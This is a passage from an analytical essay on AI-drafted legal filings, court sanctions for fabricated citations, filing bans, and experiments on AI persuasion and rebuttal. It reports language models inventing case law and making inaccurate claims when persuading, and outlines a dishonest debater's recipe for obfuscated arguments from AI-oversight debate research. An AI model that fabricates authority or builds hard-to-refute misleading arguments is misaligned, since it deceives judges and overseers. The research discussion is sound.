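A plaintiff has to prove the same facts whether a person or a machine drafted the complaint. Courts have ruled for parties whose lawyers cited cases that don't exist. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 over AI errors and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects such cases, told AFP that these lawyers ruin their credibility but sometimes win because they were right on the merits.

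Invented citations create extra checking, often more than missing evidence does. If a dry cleaner's customer can't produce a receipt, the judge can simply rule against her. But a citation is a claim about what the law is, and neither side has a burden of proof on that. Judges have to get the law right even if both sides are wrong, so a judge who discovers that a case is fake may have to look for a real one.

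### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers must sign what they file in US federal civil cases, and people without a lawyer must sign for themselves. Signers don't have to prove their case at this stage, but they must make a reasonable inquiry before signing. They certify that they believe the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation.

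A lawyer who cites an invented case breaks this promise. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed material from ChatGPT. Neither the opposing lawyer nor the court could find several of the cases cited in the filing, according to the IBA's *UK judge warns lawyers about risks of AI use in court*. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

A court can usually avoid deciding who or what wrote a filing, because the signer is responsible for all of it. In *Reddy v. Saroya*, an appeal in Alberta, a lawyer filed an argument prepared by a contractor, and opposing counsel pointed out that several cited cases seemed not to exist. The contractor denied using a language model, though the lawyer later thought this might have been a lie. Canadian Lawyer's *ABCA says lawyer who banned firm from using AI tools responsible* reports that the court held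 the lawyer responsible anyway. In the English case *Ayinde*, the judge could not determine whether a barrister had used AI. BIICL's *AI fabricated citations and the legal profession* explains that he found it sufficient that she had not cared whether the cases she cited existed.

Self-represented litigants make the same promise under Rule 11 as lawyers, but what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, and judges usually expect less of someone without legal training. In a 2023 notice, Alberta's courts urged both lawyers and self-represented litigants to take case law from authoritative sources and to have a human verify anything a model wrote, Commercial Litigation Blog reports. A layperson can often confirm that a case exists, but may not be able to tell whether it supports the point.

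Specialist software helps, but AI legal research tools that look up documents before answering still produced false information at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The same post mentions a change to one state's court rules, apparently Florida's, that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Signing a filing already implied most of this, but the explicit rule makes it harder for the signer to plead ignorance.

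England may go further for evidence. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure there, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A judge can look up a case but often has to rely on a witness's word about what happened, so LessWrong's testimony argument is stronger for evidence than for legal argument.

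It is practical to make the signer check first because the signer can delete a doubtful quotation as soon as a quick search fails, whereas an opponent or judge has to be sure it was invented before accusing anyone. Suppose a brief contains 23 quotations, 21 of them invented, and that looking one up takes three minutes but confirming that it appears nowhere takes 15. The signer could check the whole brief in 69 minutes, while an opponent or judge would need more than five hours.

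| Who checks | Time per invented quotation | Time for all 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | 3 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Opponent | 15 minutes | 321 minutes |
| Court | 15 minutes | 321 minutes |

If the signer skips the check, the opponent and the court could spend a combined 642 minutes on it, more than nine times as long as the signer would have needed. The 23 quotations come from a real brief, but the times are hypothetical.

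### Noland v. Land of the Free

Sylvia Noland worked as a leasing agent for the owners of two properties in Los Angeles. She sued them in 2018 over unpaid wages, a $60,000 commission and other complaints. The trial judge granted summary judgment, ruling for the owners without a trial because he found no factual dispute that needed one. Noland appealed, and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to "enhance" the briefs.

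In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and that the reply brief contained many more. Most of the cited cases were real. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated motions for summary judgment, but that decision never mentions summary judgment. A search for case names, like the reference checks at ICLR, would have missed most of the fabrications, because finding them required someone to open each case and look for the quoted words.

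The court could have struck out the brief or dismissed the appeal, but it decided the appeal on its merits because nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done, and because the owners had already answered her arguments. Noland lost the appeal. Her main argument, that the trial judge had no power to consider a second motion for summary judgment, contradicted a 2005 decision of the California Supreme Court.

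The judges ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and they had another copy sent to the State Bar. They said they had spent excessive time looking for the fake authorities and then had to research the issues without the plaintiff's help. They rejected his excuse that he had not known AI could invent cases, because the press and other courts had been discussing the problem for years.

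The court called the penalty conservative, given his remorse. In 2013 another California court said recent penalties for frivolous appeals ranged from $6,000 to $12,500, generally based on what such an appeal costs the court. But a penalty that only covers those costs may be too small to deter. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour saves $460 by skipping the 69-minute check. If a $10,000 fine is the only consequence, the lawyer comes out ahead on average if the chance of being caught is below 4.6%. The risk to the lawyer's reputation is a further deterrent.

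The owners had asked for all their legal fees and costs. The court refused to make Mostafavi pay them anything as a sanction, for two reasons. Their lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications, and seemed to have learned of them only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself. They also had not filed a declaration stating their fees and costs.

The court awarded the owners their appellate costs at the end of its opinion, although LawNext's *A new wrinkle in AI hallucination cases* (2025) reports that it refused both fees and costs. In California, appellate costs ordinarily cover expenses such as filing fees, not the much larger bill for a lawyer's time.

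### Whether opponents have a duty to detect fabrications

LawNext called *Noland* possibly the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect and report an opponent's fake citations. The law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) warned that lawyers who don't might now risk losing fee awards. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* goes furthest, presenting the decision as a ruling that proactive detection is best practice.

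That overstates it. The passage on the owners' fees is three sentences long and doesn't set out any general duty. The court withheld a payment from the owners but didn't punish their lawyers. It also said that payments to opponents would be appropriate in some cases. The missing declaration was a serious obstacle in itself, because without it the court had no figure to award.

The ruling is better understood as a condition on compensation, similar to a burden of production. A party who wants to be paid for checking must show that it did the checking and what it cost. The owners' lawyers can't have spent much time checking false quotations if they didn't know the quotations were false. But they did have to answer an appeal that the court considered frivolous even apart from the fabrications, so their not knowing about the fabrications would alone be a weak ground for denying them all compensation.

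Under Rule 11, a federal judge can order a lawyer to pay an opponent's fees only if the opponent moved for sanctions. If the judge raises the problem unprompted, any fine goes to the court. Before filing that motion, the opponent must give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A careless lawyer can therefore let the other side do the checking, withdraw the brief and avoid paying under Rule 11, although judges have other powers to award fees.

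No published ruling since *Noland* appears either to impose a duty to detect fabricated authority or to reject one. In November 2025, another division of the California Court of Appeal cited *Noland* in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* when it ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him for relying on fabricated authority. That order applies *Noland* to the person who signed the filing, and nobody disputes that the decision covers signers.

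Opponents have done better where they raised the problem themselves. In *Ayinde*, the defendant's solicitor asked the court to make the barrister and the law centre she was working with pay the costs they had wasted, and the judge ordered them to pay £2,000 each. According to Mondaq's *Reality check*, the opponent in *Reddy* wanted the lawyer to pay personally, arguing that its own counsel had spent significant time searching for nonexistent cases. Commercial Litigation Blog lists *Reddy* among the cases in which Alberta's courts awarded extra costs. These outcomes aren't directly comparable with *Noland*, because losing parties in England and Canada normally pay some of the winner's legal fees anyway.

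A spot check would have taken the owners' lawyers only minutes. If they had picked two of the 23 quotations at random, the chance that both were genuine would have been (2/23) × (1/22), or about 0.4%. But if only one quotation had been false, the same check would have had less than a 9% chance of finding it. An opponent can easily catch a brief with as many false quotations as Mostafavi's, but may have to check almost every quotation to find a single fake.

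A strict duty would also make clients pay for checking the other side's work, even when that work was accurate, and would be hardest on opponents who have no lawyer. Paying opponents who report fabrications avoids both problems and makes careless signers more likely to be caught.

### How many cases courts have found

Counts of fabricated-citation cases usually come from Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. NPR (2025) reported that it listed 206 cases in July 2025. A copy of the page saved in April 2026 lists 1,352. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company's blog, the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 (68%) were American.

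The total has grown more than tenfold in 15 months, at a fairly steady pace. Charlotin added roughly 125 cases a month between July 2025 and April 2026, and roughly 140 a month after that. These figures include older decisions that he found late, so they only approximate how often courts issue new ones.

The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, fakes that an opponent spotted but the judge never mentioned, and filings withdrawn in time. If opponents and judges check more carefully, the total will rise even if people file no more fakes than before. The database therefore can't show what share of AI-drafted filings contain invented citations.

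Britain has fewer known cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 by late October, including suspected ones.

Judges sometimes catch errors in AI-drafted text themselves. In spring 2026, a junior solicitor at the law firm Pinsent Masons used AI to draft two emails to the High Court in London about an insolvency case. One relied on a provision that supposedly let the court free departing liquidators from liability. Judge Mark Mullen wrote that this "came as a surprise" because he had never heard of it, according to City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for 'misleading' AI letters sent to court*. A judge less familiar with the insolvency rules might have accepted it.

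### Long and irrelevant filings

An argument can be useless even if every citation is accurate, and searching a database won't reveal that. English lawyers told the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, that they receive long emails with no real legal point and letters that apply American law. Ignoring these is risky, as silence was for B in Wigmore's example, because a lawyer can't be sure which paragraph the judge will take seriously. The client pays for the reply. Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote in January that AI blunders waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, AFP reports.

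A case before the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal in September 2026 involved a 132,000-word argument produced with ChatGPT. Reading it once at 250 words a minute would take almost nine hours, not counting the time needed to check citations or write a reply.

In a British employment tribunal, a claimant whose complaints included discrimination over vegan beliefs asked the judge to reconsider a decision and sent four documents totalling 47 pages. The judge thought AI had written them. According to the Law Gazette, she wrote that they were repetitive and hard to follow in places, and that tribunals find it easier when people make their points in a single document in their own words. Her reason was clarity, so she would presumably have accepted a short, clear draft written by AI.

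In *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v. Gerber*, a party without a lawyer told Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal that he had used AI to prepare his submissions. Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*, reports that Griffin, ruling on 7 October 2026, did not identify any particular AI error in them. She described a wider trend towards wordy, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible documents, and suspected that AI had written at least some of them.

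Griffin warned future litigants that judges can't give unlimited time to irrelevant AI-generated submissions, and won't always be able to explain at length why an argument is baseless. These remarks limit only part of a judge's duty to respond. A judge who follows them saves time on writing, but still has to read enough of a submission to know it is irrelevant. The opponent saves time only if the judge tells them which points they can leave unanswered.

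Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that she had heard similar complaints from judges and tribunal members across Canada, who must receive long filings and consider how to deal with them. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, said the city already had too few judges to hear every application, for reasons beyond AI.

A strict page limit on how litigants outline their case would save more work. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, suggested such a limit would help judges. Claimants would have to choose their important points, and judges and opponents would have less to read. But a chatbot can shorten a document in seconds, so the limit would do little to reduce the number of claims. It could also hurt someone with a complicated case who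 can't tell which facts matter.

### Orders that stop a person from filing

Some judges have gone further and refused to accept any further filings from a particular person. After his divorce, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge. His first complaint, written by hand, asked for $275,000, and the federal court dismissed it within a month because it had no jurisdiction. Three months later, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, which draws on a *New York Times* report, Sauve filed a typed complaint prepared with ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 other filings. Court staff had to read, catalogue and enter every one in the public record.

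Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling and ordered the court to shred any further filings from Sauve without notice. He wrote that a plaintiff can't leave a court to search hundreds of pages for facts or arguments that might support the claims. American judges must read self-represented people's filings generously, but they don't have to assemble the case. In Germany's social courts, by contrast, judges must look for the facts themselves.

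The order saves work mainly for the clerks and the judge, but also for the three people Sauve sued, who would otherwise have had to consider whether each new document needed an answer.

In November 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal ordered the clerk to reject any future filing from Willie Joe Jones unless a lawyer in good standing with the Florida Bar had signed it, according to Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*. Jones, a disbarred Florida lawyer with a fraud conviction, had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them generated with AI. He filed about four documents a month, a far slower rate than Sauve's.

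Under this order, Jones can still make an argument if he finds a lawyer willing to sign it. That lawyer would have to check the document first and could face discipline for filing nonsense. Jones's lawyer would therefore do work that the court and the other side had been doing, and Jones would presumably pay for it.

Two months earlier, the same court had criticised a family lawyer, Jaclyn Soroka, for what it called "AI slop". It said abusive AI filings clog the courts and cause delay and expense for the other side. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Soroka denied using AI to write court documents. Her denial doesn't affect the ruling on her motion, which the judges found frivolous, legally insufficient and too late. It might matter if they refer her for discipline, as they said they might.

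The main objection to filing bans is that they can shut out people who have no other way to be heard. Sauve was living in his car, and a rule like the one imposed on Jones would amount to a complete ban for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Sateesh Nori, a legal aid lawyer in New York, told the *Times* that up to half of the low-income tenants facing eviction there come to court without a lawyer, despite a 2017 law guaranteeing them one. Penningtons' *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* notes that British employment tribunals have no legal aid. Michael Scudder, a federal appeal judge, has written that AI shows "great promise" for people who can't afford a lawyer or represent themselves effectively.

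Some litigants who use AI win. An Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used it to win a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter (Rose, 2026, *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*). In November 2026, a High Court judge let at least two successful litigants without a lawyer recover the £1,488 they had spent on a subscription to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*).

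These successes are a good argument against restricting everyone who uses AI, but the American orders apply to two individuals. Both had already filed dozens of documents, and Schiltz had ruled on two complaints before he stopped accepting more. The order against Sauve is harder to defend than the one against Jones, because the court will destroy any future filing unread, even one that contains a valid point. When Wikipedia editors presumptively remove someone's text, they also assume that the person's past contributions predict the rest, but any editor can save a good paragraph. American courts often use a milder order that makes a litigant ask permission before filing. Someone then has to read the request, but can ignore the other 49 documents.

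British employment law requires more proof before a tribunal can restrict someone from bringing cases. The government's senior law officers must apply for the restriction and satisfy the tribunal that the person has brought vexatious proceedings habitually, persistently and without reasonable grounds. The Employment Appeal Tribunal quoted this test in *The Attorney General v Ms Sandra Messi* (2026), a case that did not involve AI. The test protects an unpopular litigant with a genuine claim, but it is meant for people who keep bringing cases and would not help a judge faced with one enormous document.

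Bans on individuals can't do much about the overall rise in lawsuits either. A court can't ban someone for flooding it with filings until they have done so, and most of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson's measure flagged came from apparent first-time filers.

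## Experiments on persuasion, refutation and reading load

Court records show how much people file, but not how a long machine-written argument affects its reader. Many complaints about machine text are based on the suspicion that a large number of claims persuades people even when the claims are weak, and that long submissions exhaust whoever has to answer them. Researchers have tested the first idea on tens of thousands of people, but there is much less evidence for the second.

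### How the number of claims affects opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The statements covered 707 issues. Most participants then discussed their statement with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

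The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The strategies also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

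Factual accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table compares the average set-up with the ones the researchers estimated to be most persuasive. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
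| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The false claims look more like a by-product than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it was no more persuasive. A writer who asks for the strongest case may therefore get several false claims without wanting any. At three minutes per claim, a reader would need 66 minutes to check the 22 claims, compared with 17 minutes for the average conversation.

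Chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The published differences imply that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. The message is the closer comparison for courts, journals and agencies, which mostly receive documents.

### Whether skilled people can match the machine

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) extended earlier work by comparing AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI was more persuasive than even the strongest human group, 56 competitive debaters who included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned more money the more they persuaded.

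The researchers then tried two ways to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Separately, they limited the AI's replies to the length and speed of human ones.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
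| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive they were. But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the coached debaters must have made fewer than five.

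Readers were bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false. Much of the persuasive effect wore off over the following months, though that does little to help a board that votes the following week. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

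These participants were paid volunteers who had nothing at stake and heard only one side. A judge usually hears from an opponent and has to give reasons, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in court. But judges, like the participants, probably can't rely on their impression of a text to tell which claims are false.

Newer models may make even more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 study's persuasion prompt and 60 of its issues. Its chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The newer model is the obvious explanation, although the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

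### Emails to US state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether state legislators would respond to machine-written letters. They had students write letters for and against positions on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and gave these to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as examples. They then emailed human-written and machine-written versions to the legislators. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, their own account for Brookings, reports 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators.

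In the experiment reported in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. The response rates were almost identical for emails on gun control and health policy, but the rate for machine-written emails was about four percentage points lower on policing, taxes and reproductive rights.

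A reply shows that an office spent time on an email, but it doesn't show that the email changed anyone's mind. The students also wrote their letters for the experiment, so an office that answered one had not recognised a genuine constituent either. If half the emails came from each source, offices sent about 5,300 replies to letters that nobody wrote out of concern about the issue.

Some recipients did spot fakes. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and current ones are unlikely to make that mistake. Some legislators represent districts so small that they can check a name from memory, which still works however well the email is written.

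### Machine-written rebuttals

Producing relevant facts quickly also helps people answer false claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a conversation averaging 8.4 minutes, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic.

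Belief fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later. In the first of the two main experiments, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended up thinking their theory was more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

Eight minutes is far less than the three days Jeff Yates spent checking one video, but Yates had to establish what was true, whereas most of the theories in the experiment were familiar ones that other people had already investigated. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the method on newer claims, just after two political shootings, and it still worked. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, it reduced belief more than the control conditions, which included a static fact sheet, according to an earlier abstract of the study. However, the conversations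 after the assassination of Charlie Kirk did not make people less inclined to believe theories about a later mass shooting, so some of the work has to be repeated for each new event.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) later tested what makes these conversations effective by removing possible causes one at a time, in two studies with 2,193 participants in total. In the first study, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

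Halving the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. This need not conflict with the debating experiment, where shorter replies eliminated the AI's lead. Those shorter replies cut the AI's claims by two thirds, whereas the shorter conversations cut them only from 26 to about 18. Each comparison was also too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about half the effect.

A single written message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is the most useful result for people who answer letters, since a letter normally gets one reply. That reply can apparently be shorter than a chatbot would make it by default, provided it contains the relevant facts.

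People do not seem to change their minds merely because they think a computer must be neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues work even when participants think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. The evidence on disclosing the AI's purpose is less consistent. Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss of persuasion when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, while the main finding of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* is that such a warning reduces persuasion. Both results can be right, because the study by Costello and colleagues could have missed a moderate reduction.

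### Whether cheap rebuttals favour the truth

The same technique can spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a model then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. Standard GPT-4o produced similar results.

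Two results suggested that the truth had an advantage. Belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of those who heard the case against the theories and 7% of those who heard the case for them. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its case against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, while its case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. People who had heard the false case were also more sceptical than at the start after a second conversation corrected it.

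But someone who sends a machine-written complaint has no reason to add that instruction, and a recipient who asks a chatbot for a rebuttal will probably get a convincing one whether or not the complaint is justified. Suppose the dry cleaner uses a chatbot to answer the customer's twelve-page letter. He saves hours of writing, but if he doesn't check the reply, the judge now has two unreliable documents to read. Using a chatbot to reply therefore reduces the work of responding much more than the work of finding out who is right.

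Relying on machine help may also weaken a reader's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with an AI raised their accuracy by 21%. But when they judged new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. The study is small, and participants may have grown bored with the task, so the decline is a reason for caution but not a firm estimate.

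### Arguments too tangled to refute

To rebut an argument, a reader has to identify a specific error in it. If a citation is fabricated, the reader can point to the exact sentence that is wrong. But some arguments are known to be wrong even though nobody can say where the error is.

Researchers came across this problem while working on debate, a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs argue opposite sides, and each exchange narrows the dispute until a person can settle it. For example, one AI writes a large program and the other claims that a particular function gives a wrong answer. The debate narrows to a single question, such as which version of a code library is installed, and the judge only has to check that.

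In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tried the method with people playing the AIs and arguing about physics problems. They reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a report gives a 200-step argument that a tank is watertight, and the argument fails if any step is wrong. An inspector has seen the tank leak, so she knows the argument contains an error. If only one step is wrong and she checks 10 at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Suppose a judge who hasn't seen the tank starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If the 10 steps checked are all correct, the judge should think the argument is about 51% likely to be sound. If 100 steps are checked and all are correct, this rises to only 67%.

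The inspector could win by showing the judge the leak. Disputes are harder to judge when the expert's knowledge rests on experience that a layperson can't check. Barnes and Christiano also give a mathematical example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X either. The honest debater can be certain that one of the statements is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, which is far harder.

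The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Choose a related statement that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the statement is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat with further statements.

If the answer is wrong, some of these plausible statements will be false, and the debater can use them to support almost anything. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot for more support could plausibly end up with such an argument by accident, but the experiments did not test this.

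The judge can't solve the problem just by reassigning the burden of persuasion. Obfuscated arguments win if the challenger has to identify an error, but many long, sound arguments lose if the person making the argument has to eliminate every doubt. Barnes and Christiano found honest explanations of their physics problems that took about 30 statements to get halfway.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a different division of labour in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the error. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find a fault, the estimator wins.

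In the tank example, the estimator could give every step a slightly lower probability than the prover argues for. A prover that can't locate its own error can't reliably show that any particular estimate is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computing power.

An honest prover is guaranteed to win only under stronger conditions. It must be able to break its claim into parts that it can settle, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The 200-step argument is not stable. If the steps are independent and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has an 82% chance, but at 99% per step that falls to 13%. An argument that needs only three of five independent tests to give the right result is more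 stable. If each test has a 90% chance of doing so, the conclusion has a 99.1% chance of being right, and lowering each test to 89% hardly changes that.

The method rejects some true claims because their only practical proofs are too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. That is reasonable in AI training, where the developer can use another training example, but harder to defend for a benefits claimant with only one claim. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can draw on correct human answers to the simplest questions. In an early version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors later found and fixed it.

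The method is meant for training, not for tribunals, but human readers could use part of it by asking for several independent pieces of support instead of a longer chain of reasoning. The curl project asks for working demonstrations, which serve a similar purpose.

### Evidence that readers become exhausted

Exhaustion could show up as slower work, more mistakes or people giving up. The persuasion and rebuttal experiments were not designed to measure it, but two of them recorded behaviour that provides limited evidence about it.

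In the second study in *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of participants dropped out after starting to argue with the AI, compared with 2.4% of the control group, which chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs, and 0.8% of those who received only one message. Costello and colleagues report that drop-out differed between the groups by more than chance would explain. Some people may have left because a conversation takes longer than reading one message, or because they disliked being contradicted. In the first study, where one group's conversations were half as long, drop-out did not differ noticeably between groups.

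The debating experiment gives no sign that long messages drove people away. People who talked to the unrestricted AI received about 1,900 words (estimated by multiplying the averages), and those who talked to the restricted AI received about 350, but both groups kept going for about six and a half exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left readers less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, readers scrutinized the messages less, which can happen well before they feel tired. The conversations lasted only a quarter of an hour, so they are weak evidence of how a caseworker would respond in the eighth hour of work.

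Workplace records measure output over longer periods. At the social court in Duisburg, the number of cases completed per judge fell by only about 2% in 2025, even though many more were arriving. In US federal courts, self-represented cases have not visibly slowed, even though dockets have grown. These figures are evidence against a collapse in productivity, but they don't measure judges' mistakes or unpaid hours.

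Most of the remaining evidence is self-report or estimate. Stenberg's account of overwork at curl is credible, but the person-hours he published measure workload, not fatigue. Neblo (2025) told Congress that messages from constituents "regularly overwhelm congressional staff", citing work from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites an estimate that many congressional offices spend about half of their staff resources on communication with constituents. It also cites an audit in which about 40% of requests for information about applying for public housing got no reply. Both figures suggest that offices already had little spare capacity, but neither measures how much machine-written text added to their workload.

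The SODA paper whose empty proofs got past expert reviewers is the closest thing to a measured error. The reviewers may have been tired, or may just have stopped reading early. None of this evidence directly tests whether machine-written text tires readers, or whether it tires them more than human writing of the same length.

### An experiment that would measure exhaustion

A direct test would need professional readers, a realistic queue and files whose correct outcome is known. For example, researchers could recruit 180 benefits caseworkers for a six-hour day and randomly assign them to three groups. Each caseworker would have to decide every claim and write a short reason, so nobody could get through the queue by skimming.

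| Group | Claims in the queue |
|---|---|
| Short | One page each, written by people |
| Long, human | The same facts in ten pages, written by people |
| Long, machine | The same facts in ten pages, written by a language model |

Every caseworker would judge ten short test files at the start of the day and ten more at the end. Some files would contain planted errors, such as an invented regulation. The two sets would be equally difficult, and half the caseworkers would get them in reverse order. If the groups did equally well in the morning but the long-text groups missed more errors at the end of the day, the reading had tired them. If the long-text groups processed fewer claims but remained just as accurate, the longer text had made checking slower without tiring them.

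Comparing the two long-text groups would show whether machine authorship has an effect apart from length. The researchers should also ask everyone how tired they feel, but report the answers separately, since people can feel tired and still work accurately, or make mistakes without noticing.

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would require about 290 independent judgments in each group. Ten judgments by the same person are not fully independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, 600 judgments by 60 caseworkers provide about as much information as 316 independent ones, which is just enough for one group.

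A one-day experiment is too short to show whether people resign. Researchers could follow perhaps 40 offices for a year, with a randomly chosen half introducing a page limit immediately and the rest doing so afterwards. Comparing sick leave, departures and the number of decisions reversed on appeal between the two groups would show whether shorter submissions protect staff, and whether they make decisions worse by leaving out facts that claimants needed to include.

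## Arguments for and against new rules

Courts, journals and public offices can't wait for experiments like these before deciding how to handle machine-written submissions. Some people think the existing rules are good enough. Others want submitters to do more of the checking or pay for it, or want institutions to expand to deal with more claims.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

The argument for changing nothing has three premises:

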